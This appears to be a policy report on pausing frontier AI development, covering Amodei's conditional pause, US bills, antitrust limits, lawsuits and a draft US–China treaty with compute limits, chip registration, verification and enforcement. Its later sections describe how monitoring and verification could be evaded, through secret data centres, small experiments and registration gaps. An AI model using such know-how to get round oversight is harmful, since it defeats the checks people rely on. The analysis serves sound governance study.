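On 30 November Amodei was still rejecting a pause. Six days later he wrote on X that the American industry should join a global pause that included China, but shouldn't pause alone. He called the chances of China agreeing "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would also have to be verifiable. Anthropic had described a workable pause in much the same way in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

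EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that Amodei doubts a global halt would last. He thinks a more realistic outcome is that democracies regulate their own companies and restrict China's access to chips, while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. In terms of the payoff example, he expects China's leaders to put the risk of racing above 20% without persuasion from abroad. That is possible, but they might decide that an American lead threatens them more.

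Amodei's December statement resembles a promise with a participation threshold, and it rightly makes the threshold depend on other countries joining. A threshold based only on computing power would be useless here, because American companies have about 90% of the two countries' combined computing power and could pass a two-thirds threshold without any Chinese signature. But Amodei hasn't said which other countries must join, what would count as verification, or how long the pause would last. Anthropic also gives up very little by making a promise that he thinks will probably never take effect.

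He could make it more useful by publishing those terms and asking other American companies to sign them, so that Beijing would know what it could get by agreeing. Even then, Beijing would have little reason to accept an offer from companies that can change their minds. It would want to know that the US government could make them stop, and Trump has so far refused to try.

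## National law as the binding force

Congress could make American developers stop whether or not their managers agreed. Anthropic dropped its duty to pause in February 2026 by rewriting its own policy, but a company can't undo a statute, even under a new chief executive. Repealing one takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal. A company that breaks a statute can face fines or a court order.

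A statute also applies to a company's competitors. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but thought it would take legislation to make every company accept them. He compared going without legislation to what happened with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

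No American statute can bind other countries or a later Congress. Congress votes on agencies' budgets every year, so opponents could undermine a pause without repealing it by refusing to fund the inspectors. A president can also decline to use a power that Congress has granted. A law saying that an official "may" halt a dangerous model is therefore much weaker than one saying that the official "must", especially under a president who has promised not to slow AI development.

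### The proposals in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI had been proposed by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants something stronger, which Berkowitz says would force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

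| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides | What a developer faces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A judgement that it is dangerous | Commerce Department, using private verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July version) | Revised since July; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval before release | Commerce Department, using private verifiers | No release without a licence | Before the Senate since 3 December |
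| SAFE AI Act | Failing government standards, or an emergency order | Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to others | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Sanders's ban | Being among the most advanced AI | Congress, through the law's definition | The work becomes illegal | Not passed |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they had published a 269-page draft of a broader bill only seven weeks earlier. Under the July version, all frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time they released it. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally. State attorneys general could enforce the fines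 if they opted in, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That would help if a president didn't want to enforce them.

The fines are far too small to enforce a pause, though they might get a report filed on time. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for about 55 years to cost $20 billion, the gain from breaking a promise in the earlier example. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the July bill's stronger power was to suspend a model's development or deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

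Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a government licence. The Trump administration already does something like this informally. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. But a licence required only for release does little about recursive self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

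The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, published its draft text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reports. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally as well as before release. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

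That is the closest any of the three bills comes to a pause. Its effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject a bound that a developer set too high. The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to other people. Unlike a fixed fine, liability grows with the damage, but no company could pay for the worst catastrophes.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act has a high threshold. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An earlier House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order companies to shut a model off or slow it down. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*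 (2026), companies would also have to build the technical means to obey. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to end a training run in September, so meeting this requirement would take some work.

A ban like the one Sanders wants wouldn't need a test result or an emergency to trigger it, so its effect would depend almost entirely on how Congress defined superintelligence. A narrow definition could let developers continue until they had almost built superintelligence, and a broad one could force them to withdraw products already on sale.

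California may vote on a moratorium before Congress does. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so a state law could cover much of frontier AI development, though the companies could try to do the restricted research in another state. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws.

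### Whether a law could start in time

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, two years after the draft appeared. At a 24% yearly chance of AGI, roughly what Demis Hassabis's forecast implies, there is a 42% chance that AGI would come first. At 60%, roughly Shane Legg's rate, the chance is 84%. For someone who puts the yearly chance at 2%, it is only 4%, and taking 18 months to write good rules seems worthwhile.

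June 2027 may be optimistic. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, but until January 2029 they will need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto to enact a law.

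The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, without the 18-month wait. For people who expect AGI soon, this is the most valuable part of the act. But if the evaluators arrive 18 months later, the secretary will at first have the power to stop dangerous models without the staff to identify them. The voluntary checks under the White House Accord could partly fill the gap. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

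Congress could also have government evaluators start testing models first and set detailed standards later. There are only about five frontier labs, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with so few, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release works only if CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with every release.

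### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and it would control the pace of frontier development more generally. The first three elements overlap heavily with the bills. The speed limits are more unusual, and the most concrete one is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may work on its successors.

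This limit does little while people still do much of the research, because they can carry on with the previous model during the wait. It would matter much more if AI took over the research. If each new model could build its successor in two weeks, a developer could go through 26 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait before each model could start work, a generation would take at least 74 days, so the developer would get through about five. Keeping older models at work during the wait would speed this up somewhat, but the wait would still prevent the fastest kind of runaway progress.

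A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades to its researchers, none of them "much stronger" than the one before. To prevent this, the law would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait. The speed limit would also depend on having evaluators embedded in the company, since nobody outside can see which model is doing the research.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

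Companies could slow down together much sooner by private agreement than by waiting for Congress, but such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest violations. Three AI companies that agreed to release nothing stronger for six months would look much like three oil companies that agreed to pump less oil.

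Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. An American society of engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, holding that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some industry should ask Congress for an exemption. Companies can legally ask together, and any of them can slow down alone, but they risk breaking antitrust law if they agree with one another on how much to slow down.

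Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On 18 September, six days after he, Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The subscribers claim this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

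The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar statements by executives on the same day don't necessarily amount to one. The four endorsements were so vague that they were nearly worthless as commitments, but that vagueness should help the companies in court. A precise, enforceable contract to slow down, signed by the executives, would have given the subscribers a much stronger case.

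The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, which could reassure companies that they may share test methods or warn one another about a model that has escaped. The experts' caution is sensible, because a broad exemption could let companies fix prices under the pretext of safety. But guidance doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. A binding agreement on pace would probably need an act of Congress to protect it, though companies wouldn't need an agreement if Congress ordered the slowdown itself.

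### Asking a court for a halt

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Four of the companies are also being sued by another group of plaintiffs, who allege that they conspired to slow down.

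A court can act without a majority in Congress or the president's consent. But an order would bind only the companies in the case, and a judge would have to decide which models were too advanced and when work could resume, without a statute to guide the decision. Halting work would also be a very large step under a law about unfair business practices. Even if the nonprofits lose, the lawsuit may make executives less candid about the dangers.

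### Objections to a statutory pause

Critics of regulation often warn of capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic gave them a good example in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft's other threshold for blocking a model was more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies".

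Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. David Sacks had accused the companies of wanting strict rules that would burden their rivals, whereas Hashim complains that Anthropic wanted lenient rules that would forestall stricter ones. Both are forms of regulatory capture. Only the kind Sacks alleged is a reason to oppose a pause, and Congress can reduce that danger by putting the heaviest duties on the largest companies, as the July FRONTIER Act did. The kind Hashim describes is a reason to write the law without the companies' drafts.

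Regulators may also fail to keep up. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports private verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with." He wants the government to rely on competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Industry groups dislike even this approach. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said that audits in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

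When a regulator falls behind, the law's default determines whether unexamined models are held back or released. Suppose the regulator can examine six models a year and developers build ten. Under a licensing law, the other four must wait, which amounts to a partial pause that nobody voted for. If developers may release any model the regulator hasn't blocked, those four go out unexamined. People who fear a catastrophe should prefer licensing, and people who fear a permanent pause should insist on a deadline for each decision.

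Finally, a pause could drive the work abroad. Researchers can move in a few weeks, but large data centres take years to build, and most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Congress could restrict chip exports and forbid American companies to continue the work through foreign subsidiaries, as it has done with trade under some sanctions. Stopping researchers from resigning and joining a foreign company would be much harder. They would achieve little at first without enough computing power, so emigration would probably weaken a pause over several years instead of defeating it immediately. The pause would weaken faster if a foreign government with plenty of chips invited them in.

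## Verifying and enforcing a halt between states

Congress could stop American developers, but stopping everyone else would take an agreement between governments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, have written the most detailed draft of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The researchers acknowledged that neither government was worried enough to sign it in 2025, but they wanted a text ready in case that changed.

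### Who would join and who would decide

Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the treaty defines as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how close they can safely get to building it, so members would also have to stop work that brings them materially closer.

An executive council would set policy, with the United States and China as its first members, and either could veto any decision. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, oversee training runs and propose changes to the limits. Other countries could join the treaty, but they wouldn't automatically get a seat on the council or a vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues think a small council could adapt more quickly. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning some of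 those that refuse. Taiwan, whose factories produce most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing it, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The vetoes create a serious weakness. Any member can request a surprise inspection of a suspected site in another country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The same rule seems to apply to a finding that either country has broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on each government to watch the other with its own spies and satellites, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both. That might be enough to detect a violation, but no neutral judge could confirm it.

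### The limits on training

The treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars or safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objected.

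Developers have already trained models well above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what abilities a given amount of training will produce, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

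### Registering the chips

The treaty measures computing power in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, but smaller clusters might have to move to a larger site, and their owners would use them remotely. Members would need the technical body's approval to move chips, and normally couldn't sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty.

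The treaty gives members 120 days to find and register every such cluster. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues use a slower timetable, which starts with the largest clusters because they could break the limit fastest.

| Power of the cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Target for registering clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Day 1 |
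| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under this timetable, a cluster of 5,000 H100s could finish a banned run in under three days, a week before its deadline. That wouldn't matter much in the first week, because a run that only just broke the limit would produce nothing more capable than existing models. It would matter more if inspectors fell months behind.

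### How the treaty would start and end

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they describe a possible path in six stages, without dates. In the first stage, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two governments were planning in November 2026 belongs to this stage. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth the treaty would take effect. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

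The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments might also want an internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles. Because amendments need consensus on the council, either the United States or China could block an end to the halt.

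Any member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might do that, but the United States or China almost certainly wouldn't. If either left, it would probably keep its chips and dare the other to respond.

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues would therefore rather have a treaty that can last for decades and end early than one that might expire before the work is done. They don't want to count on AI systems to speed up alignment research, because the first ones able to help might be neither good nor trustworthy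 enough.

This is a good reason to be able to halt for decades, but it doesn't show that a halt needs to last that long. The treaty would also keep most alignment researchers from studying stronger models, so alignment research would depend heavily on how generously the technical body granted exceptions for safety work.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on training compute, which is mostly a problem for long halts. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the limit is nine times looser after two years and about 240 times looser after five. The threefold rate comes from research published in 2024, before AI systems were doing much of the work of improving algorithms.

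There is some evidence that the current rate is higher. METR puts the speed-up at Anthropic at a factor of 1.9, though this figure doesn't separate algorithms from other causes. If algorithms have sped up by the same factor, the computing needed for a given ability now falls about eightfold a year rather than threefold (3^1.9 ≈ 8).

The table shows how long an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need to match a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train when the treaty began.

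| Years since the treaty began | Threefold a year | Eightfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 11 days |
| 5 | 3 days | 32 minutes |

The limit's margin would not last long either. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the limit. At the threefold rate, developers could build it within the limit after about four years, and at the eightfold rate after just over two.

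Members could keep lowering the limit, but they would also have to lower the size at which a cluster must be registered. After two and a half years at the threefold rate, one chip could do what 16 could do at the start. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

Lowering the limit would also be politically difficult. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If they disagreed, the limit would in effect loosen every year. One remedy is a treaty under which the limit falls automatically unless both countries vote to stop it.

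### Restricting research

The other way to preserve the limit is to stop research that would weaken it. Members would have to ban research into better AI chips, work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work that would let people train large models outside registered facilities. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as discovering new drugs or diagnosing diseases.

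Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own, and another advance like that could come with little warning. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

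How well a research ban would work depends on how many people obeyed it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If 10% remained and progress slowed in proportion, a limit that would otherwise loosen 59,000-fold in ten years would loosen only threefold. But a tenth of the researchers would probably make more than a tenth of the progress, since they would try the best ideas first. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the limit would loosen about 32-fold, so it might need to be lowered occasionally even if most people obeyed the ban.

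The ban would be hard to apply fairly. Much alignment research also makes models more useful, so officials would often have to decide whether to treat a project as alignment or capabilities research. In the United States, the ban would also raise a constitutional question. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even if its creator has never worked for the government. A 1979 case might have led the Supreme Court to decide whether this violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped it.

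### Checking that members comply

#### Finding chips through the supply chain

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends looking mainly for chips rather than data centres. A government might hide a small data centre, and several small ones can train a model together, but only a few companies make the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they need. Sales records can show who received the chips, and even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a traceable supplier.

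Governments could start tracking new chips very soon, but chips already in use are harder to find. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also makes some chips of its own. Sales records are commercially sensitive, but foreign inspectors could check a sample instead of reading them all.

Chips could eventually help to prove their own location. A chip would answer a coded message from a server whose location the inspectors know. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away. This reveals only the chip's rough location, so its owner gives up little secrecy. But the chip must be secure enough that an owner can't copy its code. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for this and similar uses would take two to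 five years to develop.

#### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could begin counting chips as soon as governments let them in, then install cameras and seals to check that the chips are not moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals worldwide.

Inspections of registered sites cannot reveal sites a government has hidden. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses at least seven megawatts of electricity, and satellites can often detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 H100s could be found, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to mask the consumption of a large data centre.

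Letting foreign officials into data centres would put trade and military secrets at risk, so the treaty would allow lighter physical access and more automated checks at the most sensitive sites. Armies and intelligence agencies might otherwise refuse to take part. However, a rival would most suspect cheating at those sites.

#### Monitoring what the chips do

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. One promising method is to limit how much data can leave a group of chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. This setup would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't have to read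 any code.

Owners could also keep a log of everything their chips do. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the log, and owners would have to show that the chips had too few unexplained hours for a banned run. This would give stronger evidence, but it requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code and data, and nobody has built one. A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip could also check its work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, but most of the methods they studied would need years of research.

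If verification isn't good enough when the treaty begins, owners of AI chips must switch them off. Better verification would let companies keep serving customers during a halt, so research on it could save a great deal of money later.

The treaty has a larger gap that was less obvious in 2025. Scher and colleagues built it mainly around training, because running the models of the day didn't seem to advance AI research much. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so a halt that starts in 2027 would also have to control what existing models do, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

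Scher suggests that automatic filters could examine every request to a model and every answer, and pass only suspicious cases to a person. AI companies already use similar filters to catch people asking for help with weapons. But the filters Scher proposes would serve a treaty authority and cover nearly everybody's use of AI, including private conversations about health or politics. Scher also considers making chips run only approved models. That would be less intrusive, but the closest precedent is copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record.

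#### Interviews and whistleblowers

Insiders can reveal activity that satellites can't detect. A defector, for example, exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme. Governments could set up interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers almost immediately. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

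Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If the project has 199 people, the number of authors on the paper describing DeepSeek-V3, the chance that at least one person reports it that year is 86%. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. The real figure could be lower in a country that punishes the families of informants. Whistleblowers will therefore become less useful as AI takes over more research.

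Interviewing researchers exposes fewer secrets than searching computers, but it can put the researchers in danger. The treaty would let a researcher's own government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher who wanted to use the interview to report violations by that government would then have to do so in front of its officials, so an anonymous channel is important.

#### Checking research

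Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research and considers automated ones best for known organizations. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets better than having people read it. Inspectors would need to confirm that the system saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Resident auditors are a more familiar option, because every American nuclear power plant has had full-time government inspectors since 1978. Scher also mentions monitoring software on researchers' work computers, which would be much more intrusive.

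Small experiments are nearly impossible to detect. Scher cites a study of two leading models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the models' new methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty leaves twice that much unregistered. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could therefore check that every large training run uses only methods on an approved list, so that nobody could apply a secret discovery on the biggest clusters.

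Secret data centres could still use it, and Scher considers them the hardest challenge. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. That uncertainty seems right, since many of the methods have never been tried against a government determined to cheat.

### Making members obey

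Outside emergencies, the treaty expects governments to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anything more drastic. Sanctions carry little risk of war, but they usually work slowly, if they work at all. They didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and an AI project could finish long before they had much effect. The Security Council couldn't act against the United States or China, because both have a veto there too.

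Cutting off AI chips would hurt a country that can't make its own, because the chips typically last only a few years and its computing power would shrink. But its existing chips would keep working until they wore out, and a government that knew its supply was ending would have a reason to hurry. The threat of a cutoff is weaker against China, which has its own chip industry. It is also more dangerous, because China might see the threat as an attempt to keep the country behind permanently.

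If these measures fail, Scher and colleagues would let members take "protective actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence of a violation wouldn't need the council's permission, though the council would review the action. The member would have to explain its aims publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues think stating this policy openly will deter violations.

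A state could try to enforce a halt by sabotaging another state's AI project, much as the United States and Israel reportedly used a computer program called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Sabotage is easier to deny than an air strike, so the victim is under less pressure to retaliate. But it usually only delays a project, and it could also shut down hospitals or banks that depend on the same data centre. The victim might also mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

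Air strikes have precedents too, including the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, so a strike on one of their data centres could start a nuclear war. Members of the treaty promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep that promise after an attack on its own data centres.

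The evidence could also be wrong. Suppose 2% of suspected sites really hold a secret project, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm at 90% of those and at 5% of the innocent ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

If a government struck after every alarm, nearly three out of four strikes would hit an innocent site. An inspection would usually show whether a site was innocent, so it is a serious flaw that the United States and China can each block one.

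Scher and colleagues mention some less violent ways to make cheating harder, which they left out of the treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. They could also build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or put important data centres in third countries. But each government would worry that the other might use its switch in an unrelated dispute, and a switch wouldn't affect chips that inspectors hadn't found.

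The threat of force is therefore believable mainly against weaker countries. The treaty would hold between the United States and China only as long as each thought racing was worse than stopping, as in the payoff example where a high enough risk made punishment unnecessary.

### Who would hold the power

The treaty would give two governments control over most of the world's AI chips, the power to decide what researchers may study, and the option of attacking countries that refused to go along. That is still less than the world government Matthew Barnett thought a ban would eventually need. A government could also use the treaty's tools to spy on dissidents or shut down research it disliked. Scher calls such misuse a major risk of many of the methods if governments adopt them without adequate safeguards.

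Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous than a halt. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would control a technology that gave them unrivalled economic and military power, with very little public oversight. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control the technology. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. They would limit any new powers used to enforce a halt by defining them narrowly, making their use public and having several countries share control.

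Their answer is convincing for somebody who expects a company to build a controllable superintelligence soon. It is weaker for somebody who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because that person would be accepting new government powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might not come for a long time. It also says little about countries outside the council, which would have to follow rules that the United States and China could change, with no veto of their own. Adding members to the council would help, but each new veto would make it harder to tighten a limit or approve an inspection.

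The longer a halt lasts, the more people the authorities would have to watch, because algorithms would keep improving. Restricting research might avoid this, since the authorities would mainly have to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance frontier AI. That would burden those people heavily, but a free society could probably survive it more easily than surveillance of everyone who owns a computer.

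### Britain's G20 proposal

The British government is proposing something much more modest. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" for AI while Britain leads the group in 2027. The G20 has not yet agreed to one. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the leaders' summit is in November 2027, and that Burnham admitted the world couldn't wait until then to act.

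*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's four principles for AI. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

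None of the principles would halt development or limit computing power. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that they were meant to start a conversation, according to a transcript published by one of its members (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also said that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. There they could see whether a company was managing its risks, but the United States and China couldn't use them to check on each other unless each admitted experts the other trusted. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead the effort but needs both countries to take part.
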